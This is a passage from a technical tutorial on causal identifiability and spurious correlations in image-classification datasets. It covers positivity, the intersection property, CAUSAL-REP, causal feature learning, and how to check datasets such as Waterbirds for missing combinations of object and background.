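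In the two-by-two table, the cells for "cow on grass" and "neither" share no row or column, so moving between them means changing the object and the setting at once. Adding pictures of a cow on a beach connects the two cells, because this combination has the same object as the first and, like the second, no grass. Pictures of an empty meadow also connect them. Either addition separates the rule "object only" from the rule "setting only", provided that annotators label the new pictures correctly.

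Larger tables need more links. If ten kinds of animal each appear only in their own setting, the table has ten unlinked groups of one cell each. Each new combination can join at most two groups, so linking them all takes at least nine more combinations. For example, if one animal already appears on grass, adding a picture of each of the other nine on grass links every group. The resulting 19 of the 100 possible combinations are enough to rule out one explanation or the other.

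Objects and settings can also be hard to separate when neither determines the other. For example, cows and sheep might each appear in both meadows and farmyards, while camels and oryxes each appear among both dunes and rocks. Only eight of the sixteen combinations then occur, in two blocks that share no animal or setting. Peters's example with the gap has the same structure. A label such as "farm animal" could depend on the animal or on the surroundings, but "sheep" can't depend on the surroundings alone, because cows appear in the same places. A picture of a cow among dunes would join the two blocks. In general, the implication still holds within each block, which Peters calls the weak intersection property. Boege notes that with yes-or-no features the intersection property fails only if each feature determines the other, so the failure described here requires features with more values.

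Even a fully linked table may contain very weak evidence. Wilson considers a person's shoe size and two measurements of their height, one rounded down to a whole millimetre and the other rounded to the nearest. The two measurements are equal or differ by one, so the non-empty cells form a staircase and the rook can reach them all. Someone who knows one measurement learns almost nothing about shoe size from the other, and might accept both conditional independences. Together they would imply that shoe size is independent of height, which is plainly wrong. Going from 1,500 to 1,900 millimetres takes 800 steps, and dependences too slight to notice at any one step add up. Wilson remarks that someone who did not know what the measurements meant would need a vast amount of data to detect the dependence. Finding no dependence in two tests on a small sample therefore does not show that there is none.

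### Separating two causes and fixing the whole rule

Linking the table shows whether the object alone or the setting alone could explain the label, but it does not determine the label of every combination of object and setting. Of the four labelling functions that fit the original cow collection, the following still fit when annotators label the added pictures by the animal.

| Combinations added | Correct label | Rules that still fit |
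|---|---|---|
| None | – | cow; grass; both; at least one |
| Cow on a beach | 1 | cow; at least one |
| Empty meadow | 0 | cow; both |
| Cow on a beach and empty meadow | 1 and 0 | cow |

Cows on beaches alone leave open whether grass is sufficient for the label, and empty meadows alone leave open whether it is required.

Statistical tests do not show whether the data leave the cause of the label undecided. Suppose a collection contains cows on grass, cows on beaches, and pictures with neither cows nor grass. Under the "cow" rule, the label is independent of the setting once we know whether a cow is present. The same is true under the "at least one" rule, because no picture in the collection shows grass without a cow. An analyst might take this independence as proof that grass does not affect the label, but the test covers only the combinations that occur in the collection.

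Distinguishing whether the animal alone or the setting alone determines the label takes fewer combinations than identifying the full labelling function, and the difference grows with the size of the table. With ten animals, ten settings and ten possible labels, 19 linked combinations are enough to separate the two simple explanations. The other 81 combinations are unobserved, so 10⁸¹ labelling functions fit the data.

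An additional assumption can fill the empty cells, for example that the score for a label is the sum of one number for the animal and one for the setting. With ten animals and ten settings, this additive model has 19 free parameters, which 19 linked combinations determine. In the cow table, scores of 1 for a cow on grass, 1 for a cow on a beach and 0 for a scene with neither cow nor grass imply a score of 0 for an empty meadow. This is correct if the label depends only on the cow, but wrong under the "at least one" rule, which an additive score cannot represent.

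### Positivity in causal inference

Researchers who estimate the effects of actions from observations call the requirement for every combination "positivity" or "overlap". *Positivity* (Zivich, Cole and Westreich, 2022) defines it as a non-zero probability of an action for every combination of confounding variables that occurs in a population. If the choice of setting in a photograph is the action and the object is the confounding variable, then positivity is stricter than linked support, because it requires every kind of object in the data to have some chance of appearing in every setting of interest.

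The formula for the effect of an intervention shows where the missing combinations would enter. If the object influences the setting and nothing else influences both the setting and the label, then

P(Y | do(grass)) = Σₒ P(Y | grass, o) × P(o),

where the sum runs over the kinds of object. Suppose all 50 cows stand on grass and all 50 camels on sand. The formula then requires the probability that a camel on grass has the label "cow". The data contain no camels on grass, so the observed proportion is 0/0. The true probability could be anything from 0 to 1, and all that can be said about P(Y = cow | do(grass)) is that it lies between 0.5 and 1.

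The combinations that the data must include depend on the intervention. *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (2026) requires only that the combinations a policy would produce lie within the range of the observed data. By the same reasoning, a developer who expects the classifier to encounter cows on beaches but never empty meadows needs labelled examples of cows on beaches, and can leave the label for empty meadows undetermined. A developer who does not know where the classifier will be used cannot justify omitting combinations this way.

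*Causal Analysis of Air Pollution Mixtures* (2024) calls a missing combination a structural violation of positivity if it is impossible, and a finite-sample violation if the sample happens to lack it. In either case researchers have to extrapolate, typically with a parametric model. For a structural violation, *Synthesis estimators for positivity violations with a continuous covariate* (2023) points out that the researcher must assume the model is correct in the region without data. The additive score for the cow table depends on such an assumption, and so does any other method that labels the empty meadow without an example of one in its training data.

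### Faithfulness and partly constant functions

Many methods for inferring causal graphs rely on an assumption called faithfulness instead. A distribution is faithful to a graph if every conditional independence in the distribution follows from the arrows of the graph. In the example with the gap, the graph A → B → X implies that X is independent of A given B, while the graph X ← A → B implies that X is independent of B given A. Both independences hold in the data, but each graph implies only one of them, so the distribution is not faithful to either graph.

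Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024), in *Factored space models*, explain why no other graph would do better. The independences implied by a graph's arrows always obey the intersection rule, so no graph can match a distribution that breaks it. Their example is a list of numbers, the mean of those numbers, and a third quantity equal to the mean plus noise. Once either the numbers or the mean is known, the other does not help to predict the third quantity.

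Methods that assume faithfulness can give absurd results on such data. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) notes that the PC algorithm, a standard method of this kind, is not sound when some variables determine others. The algorithm starts by linking every pair of variables, then removes the link between any two that it finds to be independent given others. If annotators made occasional mistakes in the cow collection, the algorithm would remove the link between label and setting, because they are independent given the object, and the link between label and object, because they are independent given the setting. The label would be left with no cause, even though it matches both features in nearly every picture.

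Assuming faithfulness for the cow collection therefore means assuming that the problem is absent. Conditions on the support are more useful for judging a dataset, because a table of the combinations that occur is enough to check them, whereas checking faithfulness requires knowing the true graph.

Another approach restricts how causes produce effects. In an additive noise model, each variable is a function of its direct causes plus independent noise. Peters, Mooij and colleagues (2013), in *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models*, proved that observations generally identify the graph of such a model, without assuming faithfulness. Their proof used the intersection property, which they guaranteed by assuming a strictly positive density. Peters later replaced that assumption with weaker ones.

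| Additional condition on a continuous additive noise model | Do observations identify the graph? |
|---|---|
| The noise can take any value | Yes, as Peters and colleagues proved |
| The noise has path-connected support | Yes, as Peters proved |
| No function is constant in the relevant range | Yes, as Peters proved |
| None of these | Not always, as the example with the gap shows |

The condition that excludes constant functions requires, roughly, that for each cause, two of its values both occur and lead to different results under some fixed setting of the other relevant variables. The support does not have to be connected. The example with the gap fails this test. When A is 1.5, B varies between 1.2 and 1.8, but f(B) is always 10. If the step function were replaced with f(B) = 5B, the average of X would rise from 6 to 9 over that range with A still at 1.5, so the influence of B would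 be visible in the data despite the gap.

This solution is seldom available for class labels, because "cow" is the right label for large and small cows alike and so behaves much like the step function. The results in the table also apply to continuous variables and do not carry over directly to class labels, although the result about the intersection property does, because it does not restrict the kind of label. A graded answer, such as how confident an annotator is that the animal is a cow, might contain information that a yes-or-no label omits.

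### What positivity leaves out

Positivity does not fix the direction of causation. Peters and colleagues construct two models with different graphs and the same distribution, in which every combination of values has positive density. In a simple version, U and two noise terms are independent normal variables with variance 1, and

V ← U + noise₁
W ← V − U + noise₂.

V is a cause of W here. But the two influences of U on W cancel, leaving W = noise₁ + noise₂, so a model in which W is a cause of V can produce the same data:

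V ← U + W/2 + noise,

where W has variance 2 and the new noise has variance 1/2. Faithfulness would exclude the first model because of the cancellation, but positivity does not. For photographs the direction is usually known from the way the dataset was made.

A more serious limitation for image datasets is that they may contain a variable nobody listed. Suppose all four combinations of cow and grass occur equally often, but every cow wears an ear tag and no other picture contains one. Tests on the four combinations would show that the label depends on the object. But a rule based on the ear tag would also fit every picture, because positivity holds for cows and grass but not for cows and ear tags.

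In causal inference, the absence of unmeasured confounding is a separate assumption from positivity. Wang and Jordan justify a version of it for images by noting that annotators work only from the picture, so nothing outside the picture can confound its relation to the label. That argument applies to the whole image. If an analyst reduces each picture to two variables, cow and grass, anything else in the picture could be a confounder.

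Adding a variable to the list can reveal a gap that does not appear in the combined table. For example, all four combinations of cow and grass might occur in daytime pictures, while night pictures show either cows on grass or neither. The combined table then has no empty cells, but a rule that looks for cows by day and grass by night still fits the data perfectly. Peters's condition accounts for this by requiring that, when there is a third variable, the support of the other two be linked at each of its values.

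Longer lists make positivity harder to satisfy, a trade-off that *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* also notes. Including the ear tag raises the number of combinations from four to eight. Ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 combinations, and twenty have more than a million.

Separating the object from everything else requires much less. If O records only whether there is a cow, and a second variable describes the rest of the picture, then a single description that occurs both with and without a cow is enough to link the whole table. In principle, one correctly labelled pair of pictures, identical except for the cow, would rule out every explanation of the label that doesn't involve the cow. To rule out the ear tag, however, the picture without the cow would still have to show the tag.

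## Why the conditions are harder to meet for pixels

In a table that counts cows and grass, somebody has already named the two variables. An image classifier's input is pixels, each stored as one number for brightness or three for colour. Training has to find the functions of those numbers that correspond to "cow" and "grass", as well as the rule that connects them to the label.

Very few arrays of numbers look like photographs. An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels with 256 possible levels each, so there are 256⁷⁸⁴ possible images, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸, and nearly all of them look like television static. Requiring neighbouring pixels to have similar levels is enough to exclude most of them. If neighbours never differ by more than 10 levels, each pixel after the first in a row of 28 has at most 21 possible values instead of 256, so at most (21/256)²⁷ of all possible rows qualify, or about 5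 in 10³⁰.

Positivity therefore fails for the image as a whole, even in a collection where cows and grass occur in all four combinations. This is often harmless, because nobody will ask the classifier to find cows in static, but it does harm when the classifier will later be used on the kinds of images that are missing. If every cow in the data stands on grass, a cow on a beach has probability zero, just as static does, and we can't tell from the pixels alone which of these gaps matters.

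### Rank degeneracy

Wang and Jordan call data rank-degenerate when some pixels are functions of the others. Many rules then fit every image in the data but give different labels to edited images, as happened when the amount of grass was a function of the animal.

The general argument takes one line. Any candidate h for the probability of label y given image x has to satisfy

h(x, y) × p(x) = p(x, y).

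Where p(x) is zero, both sides are zero for any h, so the data don't determine the label's probability there. Wang and Jordan therefore look for features of the image that cause the label, instead of trying to find the label's probability for arbitrary images. They consider only features that depend on a suitable subset of the pixels.

### Sufficient and necessary features

To define a good feature, they use two quantities from the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the modern theory of causation. For a yes-or-no feature Z and label Y, let Y(Z = 1) be the label an image would have if someone added the feature, and Y(Z = 0) the label if someone removed it. Then

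probability of sufficiency = P(Y(Z = 1) = 1 | Z = 0, Y = 0)
probability of necessity = P(Y(Z = 0) = 0 | Z = 1, Y = 1).

A feature is non-spurious if its probability of sufficiency is high, and efficient if its probability of necessity is high. Adding a dog's face to a picture without a dog makes "dog" the right label, while adding grass does not. The combined feature "dog's face and four legs" is inefficient, because a dog that loses a leg is still a dog. *Invariant Learning via Probability of Sufficient and Necessary Causes* (2023) gives the similar example of a cat's legs, which are sufficient for the label "cat" but unnecessary, since a picture of a cat may not show them.

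These definitions work well for the original cow collection, where half the pictures show a cow on grass and half show neither. Each of the four labelling rules that match the collection gives the cow a different pair of values.

| The label is 1 if the picture has | Sufficiency of the cow | Necessity of the cow | Probability of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| a cow | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| grass | 0 | 0 | 0 |
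| both | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| at least one of them | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Adding a cow to a picture of an empty beach produces a cow on a beach, and removing the cow from a picture of a cow on grass produces an empty meadow. The two probabilities therefore depend on the labels of these two combinations, which the collection lacks.

The last column is the probability that adding the feature would produce the label and removing it would take the label away. Wang and Jordan work with a lower bound on it:

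P(Y = 1 | do(Z = 1)) − P(Y = 1 | do(Z = 0)).

The bound is exact if adding the feature never removes the label. Otherwise, even a perfect experiment may leave a wide range of possible values. If the label has probability 0.5 both with and without the feature, the feature may have no effect on the label in any image, or it may produce the label in half of the images and remove it from the other half. The probability in the last column would be 0 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. *Unifying Invariant and Variant Features for Graph Out-of-Distribution via Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency* (2024) reports the criticism that bounds of this kind are too wide to be useful.

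*Seeking the Sufficiency and Necessity Causal Features in Multimodal Representation Learning* (2024) notes that counterfactual data is hard to obtain. It also defines exogeneity, which holds when setting a feature changes the probability of the label as much as observing it does. Grass is not exogenous in the invented collection of cows and camels, because observing grass makes a cow more likely but adding grass does not.

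### Three conditions on the pixels

To estimate the lower bound from unedited images, Wang and Jordan assume that a hidden common cause, such as the design of the image, accounts for all the correlation among pixels, so that the pixels are independent once that cause is known. Their Lemma 6 gives three conditions for finding the effect of a feature that depends on only some of the pixels.

| Condition | Requirement | An example that satisfies it | An example that violates it |
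|---|---|---|---|
| Pinpointability | The whole image determines the common cause | The light level of a scene, estimated from thousands of pixels | The light level, estimated from three noisy pixels |
| Positivity | Whatever the common cause, the chosen pixels can still take all their values | One pixel, if dim scenes can have bright spots and bright scenes dark ones | All the pixels together, because they fix the common cause |
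| Observability | Every combination of values of the chosen pixels can occur | Two pixels in opposite corners | Two neighbouring pixels that always match |

If all three hold, the effect of setting a feature f to the value z is

P(Y | do(f = z)) = Σ P(Y | f = z, c) × P(c),

where the sum runs over the values c of the common cause (an integral if c is continuous). The formula compares images that have the same common cause but different features. It has the same form as the formula for putting grass behind every animal, with the common cause in place of the kind of animal.

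Wang and Jordan build these conditions into a training method called CAUSAL-REP, which searches for features with a high lower bound. The method encourages positivity by penalising features that the common cause predicts too well, and observability by penalising large weights so that features rely on few pixels. These penalties make violations less likely but do not establish that the conditions hold.

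### Five correlated pixels

Wang and Jordan illustrate the calculation with 1,000 simulated images of five pixels each. All the pairwise correlations are above 0.8, and the label is a brightness score that depends on two of the pixels:

Y = 0.5 X₁ + 1.0 X₂ + noise.

The representation being evaluated has two features, X₂ and 0.5 X₁ + X₄. The second mixes a pixel that affects the label with one that does not.

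The first step estimates the common cause with probabilistic principal component analysis, a simple factor model that treats each pixel as a multiple of one hidden number plus noise. For every image, the remaining variance of the hidden number was below 0.01. Wang and Jordan accepted this as near enough to pinpointability, though they call the threshold subjective. The threshold is hard to meet with five pixels. If the pixels all have variance 1 and are equally correlated, five pixels need a correlation of just over 0.95, while for 784 pixels a correlation of 0.5 is more than enough.

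The second step is a linear regression of the label on the two features and the estimated hidden number. If the estimate were perfect and the pixels varied equally and independently around it, the coefficient of X₂ would be 1.0. The coefficient of the mixture would be only 0.2, because X₁ contributes 0.25 of the mixture's 1.25 units of remaining variance.

The third step turns the coefficients into a score for each feature. Up to a constant, the logarithm of the lower bound is approximately

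(1/2σ²) × Σ [β²(f − f̄)² + 2βγ(f − f̄)(c − c̄)],

where the sum runs over the images, β is the feature's coefficient, γ is the coefficient of the hidden number c, bars mark averages and σ² is the noise variance. With correlations of 0.95 and the coefficients above, the bracket averages about 1.4 for X₂ and 0.2 for the mixture, so X₂ gets much the higher score. CAUSAL-REP repeats this calculation while adjusting the features to raise the total score. It then trains a predictor on the chosen features alone, without the hidden number.

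### An object covers many pixels

Wang and Jordan remark that positivity is more likely to hold when the representation depends on a few pixels that are far from each other. A cow in a photograph, however, may cover thousands of adjacent pixels.

In the factor model, the difficulty grows quickly as a feature averages more pixels. Suppose all pixels have variance 1 and every pair has a correlation of 0.5. The hidden number explains half the variance of a single pixel. In an average of 100 pixels, the noise mostly cancels, and the hidden number explains 99 per cent of the variance. CAUSAL-REP's penalty uses the logarithm of the unexplained share, which drops from −0.7 for the single pixel to −4.6 for the average. A feature that subtracts some pixels from others may avoid this penalty, but objects pose another problem.

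According to Wang and Jordan, if a spurious and a non-spurious feature always occur together, CAUSAL-REP captures neither. The model requires two features from separate pixels to be independent once the common cause is known. If the features also agree in every image, the common cause must determine them both. Neither can then vary while the common cause stays fixed, so positivity fails.

The same reasoning excludes a cow even when the picture contains no grass. If every picture of a cow shows its head and its legs, "head present" and "legs present" are features from separate pixels that always agree. The common cause must therefore determine whether there is a cow, and positivity fails for the feature that the classifier needs. Taken strictly, the conditions rule out any object that is always recognisable from two separate parts of the picture. Real factor models are approximate, so in practice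 the penalty may discourage such features without excluding them.

### Results on digits and faces

Wang and Jordan first tested CAUSAL-REP on images of the digits 3 and 8 coloured red or green. Colour was correlated with the digit in training, and the correlation reversed in the test. (The paper's printed description gives both digits the same chance of being red in training, which must be a mistake, since colour would then carry no information.) They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so the best possible accuracy was 75 per cent. The factor model was a variational autoencoder, a network which here compressed each image into 64 numbers. Once the correlation between colour and digit exceeded 0.5, CAUSAL-REP did better than both an ordinary network and the autoencoder's own features. Its accuracy stayed close to 75 per cent while the ordinary network's fell quickly.

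The second test used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with 5,000 images for training and 5,000 for testing. Each row below pairs a target attribute with a spurious one.

| Target and spurious attribute | Correlation in training | Correlation in test | CAUSAL-REP | Ordinary network | Autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arched brows, eye bags | 0.784 | −0.797 | 0.539 | 0.514 | 0.499 |
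| Arched brows, earrings | 0.799 | −0.791 | 0.521 | 0.504 | 0.494 |
| Attractive, necklace | 0.793 | −0.787 | 0.537 | 0.505 | 0.485 |
| Black hair, open mouth | 0.791 | −0.795 | 0.594 | 0.566 | 0.505 |
| Moustache, black hair | 0.764 | −0.778 | 0.525 | 0.512 | 0.540 |
| Goatee, male | 0.889 | 0.053 | 0.728 | 0.566 | 0.867 |
| Moustache, male | 0.892 | 0.088 | 0.787 | 0.555 | 0.855 |

The first five rows are weak evidence. If the attributes are evenly split, random guessing would score 0.5, and none of the methods reaches 0.6. CAUSAL-REP beats the ordinary network by one to three percentage points. In four of the five rows, that margin is smaller than the spread reported for CAUSAL-REP's score.

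The gains over the ordinary network are much larger in the last two rows, but the autoencoder features do even better there. Wang and Jordan attribute these exceptions to a failure of positivity, since only men in the sample have moustaches or goatees. That does not explain the row on moustaches and black hair, where the autoencoder features also do better. The failure also does not make the cause of the label undiscoverable, because the sample still contains men with and without moustaches, which is enough to rule out that the label depends on sex alone.

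None of the first five pairs comes close to deterministic co-occurrence. If two attributes are each evenly split, a correlation of 0.79 leaves about 10 conflicting images in every 100, or roughly 500 in the training set. These results therefore show whether a method uses conflicting images, but very little about what it does without them.

### Independent support

Wang and Jordan also propose a way to check features without labels. If no feature causes another, and a hidden common cause can make some combinations rare but never impossible, then every value of one feature must occur with every value of the others. They call this property independent support. A missing combination shows that one of the assumptions is false. In their example, "the animal is a rabbit" and "the background is the sea" never occur together, because rabbits cannot swim.

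To score this property, they rescale each feature to run from 0 to 1, then find the combination of values furthest from any in the data. The score is that distance. They tested it on pairs of representations from four image collections, each pair containing the true features and a scrambled version. The score correctly identified the true features in 89 to 99.8 per cent of pairs. It was more accurate than two existing measures on three of the collections. On the fourth, it was right for 89 per cent of pairs, and one of the existing measures was right for 96 per cent.

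For the original cow collection, the score is useful as a warning but is a bad training target. Treating cow and grass as separate features gives a score of 1, the worst possible for two corners this far apart, because a cow on a beach is a full unit away from the nearest picture. This gap may only reflect how someone gathered the photographs, so it does not show that cows and grass affect each other. Merging the cow and the grass into a single feature gives a perfect score of 0, so training a network to lower the score would encourage it to merge them.

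### Horizontal and vertical bars

Another approach groups whole images by their effects, without choosing features beforehand. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, consider a "target behaviour", such as a person's answer or the firing of a neuron, that depends on an image and possibly on hidden causes. In their main example, two hidden coins determine a black-and-white image. The image contains a vertical bar if the first coin lands heads, and a horizontal bar if the second does. The horizontal bar makes the behaviour more likely, and so does the first coin, which affects the behaviour directly rather than through the vertical bar.

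To illustrate the difference, suppose the behaviour has a probability of 0.1, plus 0.4 if there is a horizontal bar, plus 0.3 if the first coin landed heads.

| The image contains | Probability of the behaviour, as observed | Probability if someone inserts the image |
|---|---|---|
| Neither bar | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Vertical bar only | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Horizontal bar only | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Both bars | 0.80 | 0.65 |

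Inserting an image does not change how the coin landed, so the last column averages over heads and tails. The images fall into four observational classes by their observed probabilities and two causal classes by their probabilities after an intervention. Here each causal class is a union of observational classes, and an experimenter who knows this needs to test only one image from each of the four. In a simulation of the example, Chalupka and colleagues trained a network to switch the behaviour by editing images. It failed almost 40 per cent of the time at first and about 6 per cent after twenty rounds of experiments. By then it was changing the horizontal bar and ignoring the vertical one.

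Their causal coarsening theorem states when this shortcut works for a finite set of images and a yes-or-no behaviour. Among all models of this form that produce a given observational partition, almost all have a causal partition that is a coarsening of it. "Almost all" means all except a set of Lebesgue measure zero, which has no volume in the space of the model's probabilities, just as a line has no area.

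Chalupka and colleagues' own example, taken literally, is an exception to their theorem. They describe the vertical bar as being as strongly correlated with the behaviour as the horizontal bar. With two fair coins, the correlations are equal only if the behaviour is equally likely for images with only a vertical bar and images with only a horizontal one. For instance, raising the 0.3 above to 0.4 makes both probabilities 0.5. The two kinds of image then share an observational class, although they have different effects. If the probabilities differ even slightly, the example is no longer an exception, but a finite sample may be too small to reveal the difference.

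The theorem does not list positivity among its assumptions, but its proof divides by the probability of each image, and P(behaviour | image) is undefined for an image that never occurs. The theorem still holds because it covers only "almost all" models. An image has probability zero only if it has probability zero under every state of the hidden causes that can occur, and models with that property have no volume either. In the proof, they satisfy the equation that defines the exceptions. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about models in which some image, such as a cow on a beach, is impossible. Restricting the set to images that do occur makes the theorem applicable again, but excludes cows on beaches.

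In a sequel, *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015), Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt extended the theorem to effects that nobody has defined in advance, such as patterns in the activity of 100 simulated neurons. They state that observational data alone cannot in general determine the causal partition. Their algorithm for finding it from experiments also requires the probabilities to vary smoothly from image to image. Their simulation used 10,000 images, 2,500 for each combination of the two bars, which they could arrange only because they knew the true causes.

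Ordinary photograph collections have no equivalent of the hidden coin. Chalupka and colleagues regard standard vision datasets as already causal, because people assign the labels by looking at the images. The observational and causal partitions are then the same, so the theorem provides no further information. In both partitions of the original cow collection, the cows on grass form one class and the remaining pictures form another, and neither partition includes a class for a cow on a beach.

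## Checking a dataset for missing combinations

Positivity fails for whole images in any collection, but a developer can check it for a short list of settings. The developer lists the settings that might accompany a label, records which of them each image shows, and counts the images for each combination of label and setting. The developer then looks for combinations with few or no images and decides whether the dataset leaves the cause of the label undetermined or provides only weak evidence about it.

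The list should include more than scenery. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes a language-model agent that runs experiments on image classifiers. The kinds of bias listed in the agent's instructions also make a good checklist for a dataset: settings and environments; differences in race, gender or age; and technical conditions such as lighting, angle, scale and image quality. The list should also include each image's camera, location, date and source website, which often come with the file, so nobody has to annotate them.

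Visible settings take more care to annotate. An annotator who has seen a cow may write "grass" without checking the background, so it helps to cover the object. Close-ups with no visible background need their own category, because counting them as "no grass" would make cows away from grass look more common than they are. A few hundred random images from each class are enough to reveal strong associations, and the developer can then annotate the whole collection for only the settings involved.

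### The Waterbirds training set

Waterbirds is a good dataset to practise on because its makers chose the correlation. For *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl "waterbird" and all other birds "landbird". The water backgrounds are oceans and natural lakes, and the land backgrounds are bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the training set, 95 per cent of the birds in each class are on the matching background. The paper gives the total number of training images and the size of the smallest group, and *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists all four groups.

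| Label | Land background | Water background | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 | 3,682 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 | 1,113 |
| Total | 3,554 | 1,241 | 4,795 |

There are 184 + 56 = 240 conflicting images, or 5.0 per cent of the total. Predicting the label from the background alone is correct for the other 4,555, an accuracy of 95.0 per cent, compared with 76.8 per cent for always predicting "landbird".

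Both cells in which bird and background conflict contain images, so the data can show which of these two variables determines the label. The 184 landbirds on water exclude the rules "water background" and "waterbird or water background". The 56 waterbirds on land exclude the rule "waterbird and water background".

The evidence is still weak for a collection of this size. Bird and background have a correlation of 0.87, which makes the variance inflation factor about 4. In a linear regression, the 4,795 images would separate the two effects only about as well as 1,190 images with the same mix of birds and backgrounds but no correlation. A network can also fit the conflicting images without learning the right rule from them. One that Sagawa and colleagues trained in the standard way fitted the whole training set but correctly classified only 60 per cent of the images in the worst test group.

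The overall share of conflicting images can hide a missing combination. If the 56 waterbirds on land were missing, that share would fall only from 5.0 to 3.9 per cent, but the data would no longer exclude the rule that requires both a waterbird and water. Broad categories can also hide gaps. Sagawa and colleagues name 17 kinds of waterbird and two kinds of forest, which makes 34 combinations, so the 56 images average fewer than two per combination. That may not matter for the label "waterbird", but checking the data for a classifier that had to distinguish gulls from pelicans would require a table that lists each kind of bird separately.

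The validation and test sets need their own tables. In Waterbirds, each class is split equally between land and water backgrounds in both sets, which was possible only because the makers controlled the backgrounds. If the 1,199 validation images had the same mix as the training set, about 14 of them would show waterbirds on land, and a single error would change the accuracy for that group by about 7 percentage points.

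### What an empty cell shows

An empty cell may only mean that the sample is too small. If conflicting images occur independently at a rate of 0.001, the probability that a sample of n images contains none is

(1 − 0.001)ⁿ,

which is 0.37 for 1,000 images and 0.05 for 3,000.

The same formula gives an upper bound on the rate. If a combination does not appear in n images, the highest rate p that would still leave a 5 per cent chance of this result satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. The solution is

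p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With no conflicting images in 1,000, the 95 per cent upper bound on their rate is therefore about 0.3 per cent.

For the rate within a class, n is the number of images in that class. If a class has 30 images and none are conflicting, almost a tenth of that class could still be conflicting in the source, even if the collection contains a million images of other things.

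The bound also holds only for independent images, which camera traps do not produce. The wildlife collection that Beery and her colleagues studied has 57,868 images but only 20 locations. If a combination depends on the location and appears at none of the 20, then under the bound it could still occur at up to 14 per cent of locations. Using the number of images instead would give 0.005 per cent, which is far too low.

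A table with many empty cells needs looser bounds, because each bound has its own chance of being wrong. If each of ten kinds of animal appears only in its own setting, 90 of the 100 cells are empty. For 95 per cent confidence that all 90 bounds hold, each must be about 7.5/n instead of 3/n.

Counting images cannot prove that a combination's rate is exactly zero, but knowing how someone collected them sometimes can. If a filter discarded every image of a cow without grass, that combination's cell will stay empty no matter how many images pass through the filter. The diagnosis and next step for a two-by-two table are as follows.

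| Conflicting images in the table | Diagnosis | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| None, and the method of collection excludes them | Undetermined, however large the sample | Find another source |
| None, but nothing excludes them | Undetermined by this sample | Use the bound to judge whether collecting more is affordable |
| In one cell only | The label may depend on the object alone or on both variables | Look for the other combination |
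| A few in each cell | Weakly determined | Check those images by eye, then choose a training method that uses them |

Someone should always look at the images in a nearly empty cell, because they may all be annotation errors. If all 1,000 cows in a collection stand on grass and the annotators record the wrong setting for 1 in 100, the table will wrongly list about ten cows as being away from grass. Checking ten images takes a minute and may change the diagnosis from weakly determined to undetermined.

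### Chance co-occurrence in small classes

When a class has few images, some features will be the same in all of them by luck. Hackstein and Bender (2025), in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, consider a yes-or-no feature that is unrelated to the label and present in half of all images. The probability that it has the same value in all n images of a class is

2 × (1/2)ⁿ = 2¹⁻ⁿ.

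Each additional image halves this probability, but a photograph has a great many features. The last column below assumes 10,000 features of this kind.

| Images in the class | Probability that one feature is constant | Expected number of constant features |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.06 | 625 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 20 |
| 20 | 0.000002 | 0.02 |

A feature is more likely to be constant within a class if its frequency is further from one half. A feature present in 90 per cent of images has a 0.35 probability of appearing in every image of a class of ten. But it would be a poor guide to the label, since it is nearly as common in the other classes.

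Images of other classes can also expose chance co-occurrences. If all ten pictures of a rare animal have overcast skies, and half of the 1,000 pictures of other animals do too, an overcast sky cannot be what defines the class. Hackstein and Bender point out that this works less well for features that are rare in other classes, such as copyright tags. If one photographer supplied all ten pictures and stamped each one, the rule "stamped pictures show the rare animal" would still fit the data perfectly after adding a million unstamped pictures of other animals.

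They also tested whether extra negative examples help on medical images from different hospitals. The rare class had 100 images. A cue from the hospital appeared in 90 per cent of them but in only 10 per cent of the common class. Average accuracy over the four combinations of class and cue was lowest when the classes were the same size. It rose when the common class was moderately larger and fell again when it was 30 times as large. Adding pictures of other animals is therefore a limited substitute for more varied pictures of the rare one.

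### Training a classifier on the background alone

Some background features, such as the density of vegetation or the strength of a colour cast, do not divide neatly into categories. A developer can check whether these vary with the label by removing the object from every image and training a classifier to predict the label from what is left. If the classifier does well on held-out images, the backgrounds of the classes differ.

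Removing the object from an image must not reveal the label. A cow-shaped hole would, so a rectangle is safer, provided that its size and position do not depend on the class. One test is to train a second classifier on the rectangles alone, which should do no better than chance. Shadows and reflections outside the rectangle can also reveal the object, so it helps to look at some of the covered images.

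The accuracy of the background classifier measures overlap. Suppose two classes are the same size, and let p₁(b) and p₀(b) be the probabilities of a background b in each. For every background, the best possible classifier chooses the class in which that background is more common, so it is wrong as often as the background occurs in the other class. Its error rate is

½ × Σ min(p₁(b), p₀(b)).

The sum is the overlap between the two classes. It is 1 if they have the same mix of backgrounds and 0 if they share none. Therefore

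overlap = 2 × (1 − accuracy of the best classifier).

In Waterbirds, 95 per cent of the waterbirds and 5 per cent of the landbirds appear against water, and the rest appear against land. The overlap is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10, which corresponds to an accuracy of 95 per cent.

If the classes differ in size, the developer should weight them equally in training and report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class. In the CelebA training counts in *Mind the GAP*, 24 per cent of the women and 2 per cent of the men are blonde. Because most people of both sexes are not blonde, the most accurate rule based on sex alone is to answer "not blonde" every time. This rule is 85 per cent accurate but makes no use of sex, so ordinary accuracy does not reveal the association. Answering "blonde" for every woman and "not blonde" for every man gives a balanced accuracy of 71 per cent, which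 corresponds to an overlap of 0.57.

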